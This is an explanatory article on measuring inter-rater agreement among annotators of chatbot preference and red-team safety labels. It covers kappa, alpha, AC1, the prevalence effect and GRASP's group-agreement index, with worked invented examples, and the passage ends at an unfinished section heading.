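# Grouping annotators by inter-rater agreement and interpreting the resulting blocs

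## Raters, label tables and blocs

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who label the same items independently give them the same labels. Developers of AI chatbots use such labels to train and test their systems. They pay people to choose the better of two answers, or to judge whether a model's reply was harmful. A rater, or annotator, is any person or model that assigns these labels.

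Raters often disagree, and sometimes the same few raters consistently side with one another against other groups that do the same. Statistical methods can find these groups, but interpreting them is harder because people can agree for good or bad reasons.

### Preference comparisons and red-team labels

A preference comparison is a label that records which of two model answers to the same prompt is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected these comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors ranked answers to prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36.

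The comparisons then go into a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt x and an answer y and puts out a single number, r(x, y). Training adjusts this network until the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choices as well as it can:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer, and equal scores correspond to a 50% chance for each answer. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. Each answer gets a single score, which doesn't record who judged it. If half the raters firmly prefer one answer and half firmly prefer the other, the best-fitting score difference is zero, the same as if no rater had a preference.

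Red-team labelling starts from conversations in which somebody deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers do this at Anthropic and collected 38,961 attacks. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers used the picks to train a reward model for harmlessness and the ratings to help compare safety methods. They let the workers decide what counted as "harmful" because they considered the concept complex and subjective. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had used much the same interface to collect a companion set of comparisons in which workers picked the more helpful reply.

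Other projects use different people to attack the model and to judge its responses. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, gave each of 8,360 adversarial dialogues to two raters, who marked on a four-point scale whether the model had broken a particular rule and wrote down their reasons. If their marks differed by two or more points, a third rater read both sets of reasons and added a verdict. Medical professionals rated the dialogues about medical rules, and fact-checkers rated those about public discourse.

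### The label table and its empty cells

A label table has a row for each rater and a column for each item, with each label in the cell for its rater and item. In practice, nearly all the cells are empty.

The most obvious reason cells in a label table stay empty is the cost of labelling. At OpenAI, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to cost. Task design can also leave cells empty. In Anthropic's interface, the person holding the conversation also chooses between the replies, so each comparison gets only one label unless someone organises a separate review. Ganguli and colleagues ran such a review on 1,000 attacks, under 3% of the total, with three reviewers for each. Other cells are empty because raters skipped the item. OpenAI told its contractors to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, and generally to skip those that called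 for expertise they lacked. Skipping for lack of expertise makes disagreement harder to study, because it removes labels from the items where differences in expertise would show.

Newer datasets are larger, but their label tables are hardly any fuller. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) report in *DICES Dataset* that conversations usually get three to five raters each, though in their own DICES-350 every rater labelled every conversation. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 comparisons from NVIDIA, each labelled by three to five raters from a pool of more than 6,400. A full table of that size would have about 259 million cells. Even at five labels per comparison, raters filled only about 202,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, and two raters picked at random will usually have no comparison in common. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating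 Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, planned for overlap because they wanted to study differing preferences. Their 233,319 comparisons include about 2,582 sets of answers that at least ten people judged.

Some raters also contribute far more data than others. When Bai and colleagues first sorted their crowd by output, roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data. In the red-team set, about 50 of the 300 workers made some 80% of the attacks. A bloc in a table like that may consist of a few very active workers.

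### How often raters agree

Early agreement figures are mostly plain percentages. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Agreement among the researchers themselves ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 80% on the easiest. Discussion resolved some of their disagreements, raising agreement to about 95% on the pairs they talked over.

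Two years later Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced their training data, and 77.3% among a second group who had not taken the screening test. Agreement near 73% is a little less than halfway from chance (50%) to full agreement. The figure of about 63% in Bai and colleagues instead measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, on about 320 samples that the team suspected were poorly selected.

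Agreement also depends on how a project puts the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Presumably they differed in how they weighed safety against helpfulness.

Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement on red-team labels with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale. Collapsing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and also leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55.

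Agreement figures from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators judged replies in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Their chance-corrected agreement on harm ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the model and the language, and they differed on 32 of the 720 English replies. The 17 participants in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reached an agreement of 0.799 on a five-point harm scale, but only 0.534 on replies from one model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. Across all models, they disagreed most often about whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer, the bottom two steps of the scale. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters spread evenly across 30 demographic groups judged the harm in 1,000 prompt-image pairs, and their overall reliability was 0.24.

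These numbers don't establish a trend, because the tasks and rater pools differ and the lowest figure comes from a study that recruited raters for variety.

Wang and colleagues report a high agreement of 0.890 for their comparisons, but only after keeping the three labels per comparison that agreed best and discarding comparisons where even those three lay far apart. This filtering is a sensible way to get clean training data. However, it makes the figure a nearly circular measure of how far people agree, because the labels were selected for agreement.

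### Rater blocs

All these figures are averages, so they don't show which raters agree with each other. A middling value could come from a crowd in which every pair agrees moderately, or from two nearly unanimous camps that rarely agree with each other. Each camp would be a rater bloc, which is a set of raters who agree with one another more than with the other raters, beyond what chance would produce.

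Raters may form a bloc for three main reasons. They may share values. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, some users struggling with a loss want a chatbot to affirm their faith, and others want a secular reply. They may also make the same mistake, such as misreading the instructions in the same way, and so give the same label even though it is wrong by a standard they themselves accept. Or they may know the subject equally well or equally badly. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, were unsure whether their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to judge a recipe for methamphetamine.

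In this invented table, six raters, A to F, read the same twelve red-team transcripts, and each flags six as unsafe (U). Transcripts 4 to 6 contain crude insults, and 7 to 9 contain advice on medicine doses.

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | U | U | U | U | U | U | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| B | U | U | U | U | U | · | · | · | · | · | · | U |
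| C | U | U | U | U | · | U | · | · | · | · | U | · |
| D | U | U | U | · | · | · | U | U | U | · | · | · |
| E | U | U | · | · | · | · | U | U | U | U | · | · |
| F | U | · | U | · | · | · | U | U | U | · | U | · |
| Flags | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Since everyone flags half the transcripts, two raters who flagged at random would match on six of the twelve on average. Any two of A, B and C match on eight or ten, and so do any two of D, E and F. Of the nine pairs with one rater from each group, four match on six transcripts and five match on only four. This pattern fits two blocs, though twelve transcripts is a small sample.

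A, B and C flag insults but not doses, and D, E and F do the reverse. The reason for this difference is harder to see. D, E and F might be nurses, or A, B and C might have read a rule about abusive language that the others skipped.

If a majority means four of six raters, a majority vote labels only transcripts 1 to 3 unsafe. Each of these has five or six flags, and no other transcript has more than three. The rest come out safe, including those involving insults or doses, so the result looks like a mild consensus about three bad conversations. Counting ties as unsafe adds transcripts 4, 7, 8 and 9, but the labels still don't show that different raters flagged them.

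A supervisor who scored the raters against the majority would go further astray. A, B, C and D each match the strict majority on nine transcripts, while E and F match it on seven. D would seem to belong with A, B and C, and E and F would seem careless. Keeping only the three labels that agree best would be worse still. Among six labels with two possible values, at least three are always the same, so the filtered table would show perfect agreement on all twelve transcripts. (The effect is weaker in HelpSteer3-Preference, which has a six-step scale and fewer labels per item.)

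Every rater in this table labelled every transcript. With three raters per transcript, which is more usual, the verdict on transcript 7 would depend on which three were chosen. Of the twenty possible trios, ten would call it unsafe and ten would call it safe.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using a majority vote to choose the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect when raters make errors independently. But Weidinger and colleagues warn that when groups of raters share a leaning, a majority vote risks overlooking the judgments of a minority with relevant experience, so they kept all the ratings, including the third rater's.

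It is harder to say how much a single verdict discards in practice. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. In 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the answers, so naming one winner would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted. This is weaker evidence of division than it looks, because about 80% of prompts would have had the same result if each participant had accepted answers independently and at random at the overall rate of about 65% (625 of 963 judgments).

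## Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Raters can agree often without reading the items. Two people who label at random agree half the time if there are two labels and a third of the time if there are three. They agree more often if both favour the same label. If each marks a random 95% of the items safe, they agree on about 90.5%. A raw agreement of 90% can therefore be well above chance or no better than chance, and it isn't comparable with a figure from another task.

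Chance-corrected coefficients put agreement on a scale that starts from chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Raters who agree less often than expected by chance get a negative coefficient. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance agreement.

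### Cohen's kappa for each pair

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced his kappa in 1960 for two raters. Chance, for him, means that each rater keeps their own label frequencies but hands out the labels without looking at the items. If one rater flags a share f₁ of the items and the other a share f₂, then

pₑ = f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

The first term is the chance that both annotators flag an item, and the second is the chance that both pass it. With more than two labels, each label has its own term.

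In the invented table every rater flags six of the twelve transcripts. Expected agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for every pair, and the formula shrinks to κ = 2pₒ − 1. A and B match on ten transcripts of twelve, so their kappa is 2 × 0.83 − 1 = 0.67. B and C match on eight (0.33), A and D on six (0), and A and E on four (−0.33). The full set looks like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
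|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.67 | – | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.33 | – | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| E | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 | – | 0.33 |
| F | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | – |

All the positive values are for pairs within A, B and C or within D, E and F. Pairs that cross the two groups score zero or below, and the zeros have different causes. D agrees with each of A, B and C at chance level because all four flag transcripts 1 to 3. C and F reach chance level partly because only they flag transcript 11. With only twelve transcripts, one unusual transcript can change a pair's coefficient by a third of a point.

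### Several raters at once

People running an annotation project usually want one agreement figure for all their raters. In 1971 the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss calculated one by counting pairs of labels within each item. Transcript 4 has three flags and three passes, so three of its 15 pairs of raters agree that it is unsafe and three agree that it is safe. Transcript 1 has six flags, so all 15 pairs agree. Across the whole table, 100 of 180 pairs agree, so pₒ = 0.556.

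Fleiss calculated expected agreement by pooling all the raters' labels and assuming that any two raters draw at random from that pool. Half of the pooled labels are flags, so pₑ is again 0.5, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.11.

Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) that Fleiss' kappa, despite its name, generalises William Scott's older coefficient, pi, and not Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa and Scott's pi both pool the raters' labels to calculate chance agreement, which usually gives a result close to that of Cohen's method. In one of the paper's examples, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. One finds 40 statements, the other finds 30, and they agree on 70 utterances. Expected agreement is 0.54 by Cohen's method and 0.545 by Scott's, so the coefficients are 0.348 and 0.341. In a study with 18 raters, Artstein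 and Poesio found that the choice of method never changed the result beyond the third decimal place. The choice matters more for a pair of raters who differ in strictness, because Cohen's method treats part of that difference as chance.

Klaus Krippendorff, who studies communication, built his alpha from disagreement instead. The formula in Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, is

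α = 1 − dₒ / dₑ

where dₒ is the observed disagreement and dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Chance means drawing two labels from the common pool, as with Fleiss, but without putting the first one back. This stops a label from being paired with itself. The invented table has 72 labels, of which 36 are flags. After someone draws a flag, 36 of the remaining 71 labels are passes, so dₑ = 36/71 = 0.507. The observed disagreement is 80 pairs out of 180, or 0.444, and alpha is 0.12. In a table with thousands of labels, alpha and Fleiss' kappa would be practically the same.

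The same steps applied to A, B and C alone give dₒ = 8/36 = 0.222 and dₑ = 18/35 = 0.514, so alpha is 0.57. Alpha is also 0.57 for D, E and F. The alpha of 0.12 for the whole crew doesn't show this higher agreement within each group.

### Missing labels and ordered scales

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every item, though different people can label different items. Krippendorff's alpha allows the number to vary, so it suits label tables with many empty cells.

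An item with m labels contains m(m − 1) pairs, counting each pair once in each direction. Krippendorff gives each pair a weight of 1/(m − 1), so the weights for the item add up to m. An item with four labels has twelve pairs, each weighted a third, and an item with two labels has two pairs, each weighted one. An item with a single label has no pairs and is excluded. In Krippendorff's own example, four observers sort twelve items and leave seven of the 48 cells empty. One of the remaining 41 labels is the only one on its item, so alpha uses the other 40.

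This arithmetic doesn't correct for cells that are empty for a systematic reason. If raters skip the transcripts they find hard, for example, alpha measures only how well they agree on the rest.

Alpha can also weight disagreements by how far apart the two labels are, multiplying each mismatched pair by a distance in both dₒ and dₑ. For labels that are just names, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numbers on an evenly spaced scale, it is the squared difference. For ordered grades, it depends on how often people used each grade. Krippendorff counts all the labels from one grade through the other, subtracts half the labels in each of those two grades, and squares the result.

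Suppose two raters grade six replies as harmless, borderline or harmful. They agree on four replies and, between them, use each grade four times. The distance between neighbouring grades is (4 + 4 − 4)² = 16, and the distance between harmless and harmful is (4 + 4 + 4 − 4)² = 64. Expected disagreement is then

dₑ = 2 × 4 × 4 × (16 + 16 + 64) / (12 × 11) = 23.3

If both disagreements are between harmless and borderline, observed disagreement is 2 × 16 / 6 = 5.3, and alpha is 0.77. If both are between harmless and harmful, observed disagreement is 2 × 64 / 6 = 21.3, and alpha is 0.08. Ignoring the order of the categories would give an alpha of 0.54 in both cases.

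The choice of distance therefore changes alpha considerably. Krippendorff's example with the missing labels gives 0.743 if the five values are treated as names, 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if they are evenly spaced numbers. An alpha for a harm scale is hard to interpret unless the researchers report which distance they used. Ganguli and colleagues got a higher Fleiss' kappa after collapsing their five-point scale, perhaps partly because Fleiss' kappa ignores distance. It counts a 3 against a 4 as a full disagreement, and collapsing the scale removes many of these disagreements.

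### The prevalence effect

Kappa also depends on how common the unsafe items are, even when raters match equally often. Here two raters label two batches of 100 transcripts and agree on 92 in each:

| | Half unsafe | Few unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 46 | 2 |
| Only the first rater flags | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second rater flags | 4 | 4 |
| Both pass | 46 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
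| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.887 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

In the second batch each rater passes 94 transcripts, so they would be expected to agree on 88.7% of the batch by chance. Their actual agreement is 3.3 percentage points higher, out of a possible 11.3.

Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater repeats. In the second batch, each rater flags six transcripts and the other repeats two of those flags, so kappa is about a third, and the 90 transcripts that both raters passed barely affect it.

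This matters for anyone who looks for blocs, because raters in a large project rarely see the same items. Suppose that every rater labels a share a of transcripts correctly, whether they are safe or unsafe, and that raters make their errors independently. The statistician Kilem Gwet works out what happens to kappa under these assumptions (Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*). If a share p of the transcripts is unsafe, then for two such raters

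κ = (2a − 1)²p(1 − p) / [(2a − 1)²p(1 − p) + a(1 − a)]

With a = 0.96, any two raters match on about 92% of the transcripts in every batch, but their kappa changes:

| Share of unsafe transcripts | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.51 |
| 2% | 0.30 |

If one rater's queue holds mostly routine conversations while the others review deliberate attacks, the conversations that rater shares with any colleague will be mostly safe. That rater's kappa with each colleague will then be around 0.3, while the colleagues get about 0.85 with one another. A program that groups raters by kappa would separate this rater from the rest, even though all of them are equally accurate and apply the same standard.

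A project could produce this unintentionally if it sends different topics to different raters, as STAR did with its medical dialogues, and some topics lead to more violations than others. It is safest to compare raters on the same items, or at least on batches with similar shares of unsafe items. The invented table avoids the problem because every rater labels every transcript and flags half of them.

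### The dispute over skewed labels

Statisticians have argued for decades over whether this behaviour is a defect. Gwet thinks it is, and gives an example in which two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118, only the first rater finds it in another five, and only the second finds it in the remaining two. They agree on 94.4% of the cases, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, slightly worse than chance, and Cohen's kappa is also just below zero.

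Gwet's objection concerns the meaning of chance. Kappa's expected agreement treats every label as a possible guess. In his view, raters guess only when they don't know the answer, and a guess is a coin toss between the two labels. Coin tosses would push the labels towards an even split, so a very uneven split is a sign that the raters guessed rarely. He therefore proposed a coefficient called AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but for two labels its expected agreement is

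pₑ = 2f(1 − f)

where f is the share of all labels that are flags. This is largest when half the labels are flags, and it shrinks towards zero as the split becomes more uneven. AC1 is 0.94 in Gwet's example. For the two batches of 100 transcripts it is 0.84 when half are unsafe and 0.91 when few are, so it rises where kappa falls.

Gwet also ran a simulation in which 95% of the cases had the trait and each rater guessed 5% of the time. On average, kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, and AC1 was within 1% of it. However, the simulation used AC1's own assumption that raters guess by tossing a coin and are always right when they don't guess. The result shows that AC1 works if real raters behave this way, which is disputed.

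Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. They argue that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart. When one category is very common, raters can agree often, and even be right often, by giving nearly everything the same label, so the real test is whether they pick out the same rare cases. Gwet's own example fits this argument rather well. His two raters gave seven negative labels between them but never both marked the same person negative, so the table gives no evidence that they could recognise a negative case.

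AC1 is also high for two raters who each mark a random 2.8% of the cases negative without looking at them. They would get an AC1 of about 0.94, the same as Gwet's pair, but a kappa of about zero.

Which chance correction is better depends largely on how careless raters behave. If they choose labels by coin toss, Gwet's correction is better. But a careless rater in a red-team project is more likely to click "safe" every time, and in that case kappa's correction is more accurate. When looking for blocs, it also seems right to check whether two raters flag the same rare transcripts, since a low kappa may only mean that the batch had too few unsafe transcripts to show whether the raters agree.

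Reporting agreement separately for each label avoids some of the argument. In the batch with few unsafe transcripts, the two raters together made 12 flags, of which 4 matched (33%), and 188 passes, of which 180 matched (96%). These two percentages describe the raters' agreement better than 0.29 or 0.91 alone.

Researchers still disagree about which agreement coefficient to use. *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients* examines the choice using four public datasets, including one in which six psychiatrists diagnosed 30 patients. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), a 2018 comparison of 20 coefficients on shared datasets found that their results differed significantly. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha still dominate, but criticism of them has grown since 2013.

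### Conventional cut-offs

Most researchers use one of two conventions to judge whether a coefficient is high enough. In 1977 Richard Landis and Gary Koch called kappas up to 0.2 slight, up to 0.4 fair, up to 0.6 moderate, up to 0.8 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They based these bands on their own judgement and offered no evidence for them. Medical researchers use the bands widely.

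Krippendorff's convention is much stricter. It comes from content analysis, where researchers draw conclusions from texts that people have sorted by hand. In 1980 he suggested relying on data with an alpha above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. He presented the lower limit very cautiously, and by 2004 he called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". After reviewing a decade of practice in their field, Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art".

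The two conventions can lead to opposite decisions. The best red-team agreement that Ganguli and colleagues reported, 0.55, is moderate by Landis and Koch's bands but too low for Krippendorff. *Whose View of Safety?* reports an overall reliability of 0.24, which is fair by Landis and Koch's bands but low enough to discard the labels by Krippendorff's standard. The prevalence effect makes any fixed cut-off harder to defend. The two raters who matched on 92 transcripts drop from almost perfect to fair agreement because of the mix of transcripts in the batch. The bands also don't carry over to AC1, which moves in the opposite direction to kappa as the mix changes.

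A sensible minimum for agreement depends on how the labels will be used and how much harm a mistake would do. Artstein and Poesio describe 2008 simulations in which Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta found that agreement coefficients poorly predict how well a machine-learning system will learn from the labels. A system could learn well from noisy labels if the disagreements were haphazard, but did worse with highly reliable labels if the disagreements contained a learnable pattern. A rater bloc produces such a pattern, so labels with an alpha of 0.8 and a small bloc might damage a reward model more than labels with a lower alpha and haphazard disagreements.

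### Sampling error

Any coefficient would have come out a little differently with other transcripts. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the long-run value 95% of the time. For two raters who each flag half the items, the usual large-sample formula for kappa's standard error reduces to

SE = 2√(pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n)

where n is the number of items they share. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

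For A and B, with ten matches in twelve, the standard error is 0.22 and the interval runs from 0.24 to 1.09. Kappa can't exceed 1, so the formula is only a rough approximation with so few transcripts. For B and C the interval runs from −0.20 to 0.87, and for A and D from −0.57 to 0.57. The last two intervals overlap heavily, although B and C belong to the same bloc and A and D don't. No single entry in the matrix is precise, so the evidence for two blocs is the pattern across all fifteen. Narrowing the interval for A and B to ±0.1 would take about 213 shared transcripts, far more than most pairs of raters have in a sparse label table.

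Rare labels widen the interval further, because kappa then depends on a handful of flags. For the two batches of 100 transcripts, the interval is 0.73 to 0.95 when half are unsafe and −0.07 to 0.65 when few are. If both raters had flagged one of the eight transcripts they disagreed on in the second batch, its kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42.

The formula can fail in such cases. In Gwet's simulation with 20 items, kappa varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.39, while the formula gave about 0.18, so an interval based on it would have been less than half as wide as it should be. At 100 items, the two figures nearly agreed. If both raters give every item the same label, kappa is undefined because it becomes zero divided by zero.

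Fleiss published a variance formula for more than two raters in 1971, but Gwet notes that it holds only if the raters don't agree beyond chance, so it can't be used to calculate a confidence interval. Gwet provides a formula that can. For the six invented raters, whose Fleiss' kappa is 0.11, it gives an interval from −0.10 to 0.32. For alpha, Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping. The researcher draws a new set of items at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates alpha. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

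All these intervals account only for uncertainty from sampling the items. Gwet's formulas and a bootstrap that resamples only the items both treat the raters as fixed, so a different set of raters might agree more or less than a narrow interval suggests.

### Reliability and accuracy

Labels are reliable if other people following the same instructions would produce much the same ones, so Krippendorff requires raters to work independently. By that standard, agreement that raters reach by discussion, as in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, isn't a measure of reliability. Krippendorff adds in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely.

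Reliable labels can still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and so agree on a false account. The formulas can't detect such errors because they don't compare labels with correct answers. If D, E and F had all read the scale upside down and swapped every label, alpha within the three would still be 0.57.

If every transcript has one right label, the agreement between two raters limits how accurate they can be on average. When they disagree about whether a transcript is unsafe, exactly one of them is wrong. A and E disagree on eight of the 12 transcripts, so their average accuracy is at most 67%. A and B disagree on only two, so their average could be as high as 92%. But high agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy. If A and B are both wrong about all ten transcripts on which they match, their average is only 8%.

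The ceiling exists only if each text has one right label. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, reject that assumption for some texts. Content analysts conventionally treat agreement as a precondition of validity, but an ambiguous text can support more than one reading, so careful readers may disagree without anyone being wrong. If transcripts 4 to 9 are ambiguous in this way, A and E could differ on all six and both be right.

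## Agreement within and between groups defined in advance

Researchers can use agreement coefficients to test whether age, gender or region affects how people label. They sort the raters into groups before looking at the labels, then compare agreement within each group with agreement between its members and everyone else. They define the groups first because a search for raters who agree will find some even in random labels.

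### The Group Association Index

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2024) built a framework for comparing agreement within and between groups. They usually measure agreement within a group by calculating Krippendorff's alpha from the group's own labels, and they call this IRR (inter-rater reliability). For agreement between groups they use XRR (cross-replication reliability), which Ka Wong, Praveen Paritosh and Lora Aroyo introduced in *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) to compare separate sets of labels for the same items.

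XRR has the same form as alpha, 1 − dₒ / dₑ, but every pair consists of one rater from the group and one from outside it. The expected disagreement, dₑ, comes from drawing one label at random from each side.

The Group Association Index, or GAI, is the ratio of the two coefficients:

GAI = IRR / XRR

A GAI of 1 means that raters agree with outsiders as much as with their own group. This holds whether both coefficients are 0.2 or 0.9, so the index separates the effect of the group from the difficulty of the task. Members agree more with one another than with outsiders when the index is above 1, and less when it is below 1, which Prabhakaran and colleagues take as a sign of further divisions within the group.

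The ratio can fail badly, as the invented table shows. Suppose that A, B and C work in one office and D, E and F in another, so the groups existed before anyone labelled a transcript. IRR is 0.57 in each office. The nine cross-office pairs differ in 64 of 108 label comparisons, so dₒ is 0.593. Half of each office's labels are flags, so dₑ is 0.5 and XRR is −0.19. The GAI is therefore about −3. A value below 1 is usually taken to mean that colleagues agree more with the other office than with one another, but here they agree more with one another.

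An XRR close to zero also makes the GAI unstable. If the cross-office pairs had matched 53 times instead of 44, with IRR unchanged, the GAI would have been −31. With 54 matches it would have been undefined, and with 55 it would have been 31, because XRR would have been 0.02. The difference IRR − XRR doesn't have this problem. With the actual 44 matches, it is 0.75 for either office, which correctly shows a wide gap.

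### The permutation test

A GAI of 1.2 could be due to chance, particularly in a small group. Ordinary significance tests can't show whether it is, because they assume independent observations, and labels from the same few people aren't independent. Nine raters who each label 350 conversations form 36 pairs and make 12,600 comparisons, but one unusual rater affects eight of the 36 pairs on every conversation. Treating the 12,600 comparisons as independent would make even trivial differences statistically significant.

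Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test instead:

1. Calculate the group's real IRR, XRR or GAI.
2. Shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leaving every label with the rater who gave it. Each profile moves as a unit, so a young Black woman's age, race and gender stay together.
3. Recalculate the figure for the raters who now carry the group's profile.
4. Repeat this many times, which shows what values a group of that size would get if demographics had nothing to do with the labels.
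5. Find the share of shuffles with a higher value than the real one or, if the real value is below the median shuffle, the share with a lower value. This share is the p-value.

In the invented table there are 20 ways to choose which three raters belong to the first office. A, B and C tie with D, E and F for the highest IRR, 0.57, and the next-best trios reach only 0.24. Still, 2 of the 20 choices do at least as well as the real grouping, so chance would produce such a result 10% of the time. Six raters are too few for any split into threes to get below the usual 5% threshold. (The GRASP formula counts only shuffles that beat the real value, so it would give 0% here, but exact ties are rare in large pools.)

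The test is also more lenient than it looks, because its last step sets the direction of the test based on the result. If demographics had no effect, about 10% of groups would get a p-value under 0.05, instead of the expected 5%.

Testing many groups makes false positives even more likely. GRASP therefore marks which results remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With 20 tests and a 5% limit, the threshold is 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.0025 for the smallest p-value, 0.05 × 2/20 = 0.005 for the second smallest, and so on. The result with the largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, as do all results with smaller p-values.

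Prabhakaran and colleagues report results both with and without the correction because they regard the work as exploratory. They also limited the number of combined groups they tested, to reduce the risk of finding patterns by chance.

### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

DICES-350 suits this test well because every rater labelled every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues had 123 raters in the United States label 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 each answered 16 questions about every conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation and politics. If a rater answered "yes" to any of these questions, their overall label for the conversation was "unsafe".

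Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant GAI for any age group, or for men or women as a whole. Among the five racial groups, only Latine raters had one. More differences appeared when they combined race with gender. These are all the groups whose GAI had a p-value under 0.05:

| Group | Raters | IRR | XRR | GAI | GAI survives correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Yes |
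| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | No |
| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 | No |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | No |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | No |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | No |

The table includes six of the 20 groups tested, whereas chance alone would produce about two at the lenient p-value threshold. This suggests that demographics matter somewhere in the data, although the groups overlap and the tests aren't independent. The evidence is reasonably firm only for white men.

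Latine women agreed with one another more than White men agreed with one another, but they also agreed more with everyone else, so their GAI was lower than White men's. Multiracial women had the lowest GAI, 0.31, but there were only four of them. GAI varies so much among shuffled groups of that size that the result wasn't significant even before correction.

The low figure for Asian women could reflect careless labelling rather than a split into camps, because carelessness lowers agreement within a small group more than agreement with outsiders. If three of a group's nine raters label at random, 15 of the 36 pairs within the group (42%) are unaffected, compared with 67% of pairs made up of a member and an outsider. If the members otherwise agreed with each other as well as with outsiders, the group's GAI would be about 0.63.

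Prabhakaran and colleagues also use the GAI to decide which kinds of diversity to recruit for. Their Diversity Sensitivity Index is the highest GAI among the groups on a given dimension. For DICES-350 it is 1.26 for race combined with gender, 1.14 for race, 1.07 for gender and 1.05 for age, so they recommend giving priority to race and gender. But the highest GAI tends to be larger when there are more groups and when the groups are smaller. Race combined with gender has ten groups, some of them tiny, and gender has only two large ones, so part of the gap between 1.26 and 1.07 could be due to the number and size of the groups.

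### Offensive comments in eight world regions

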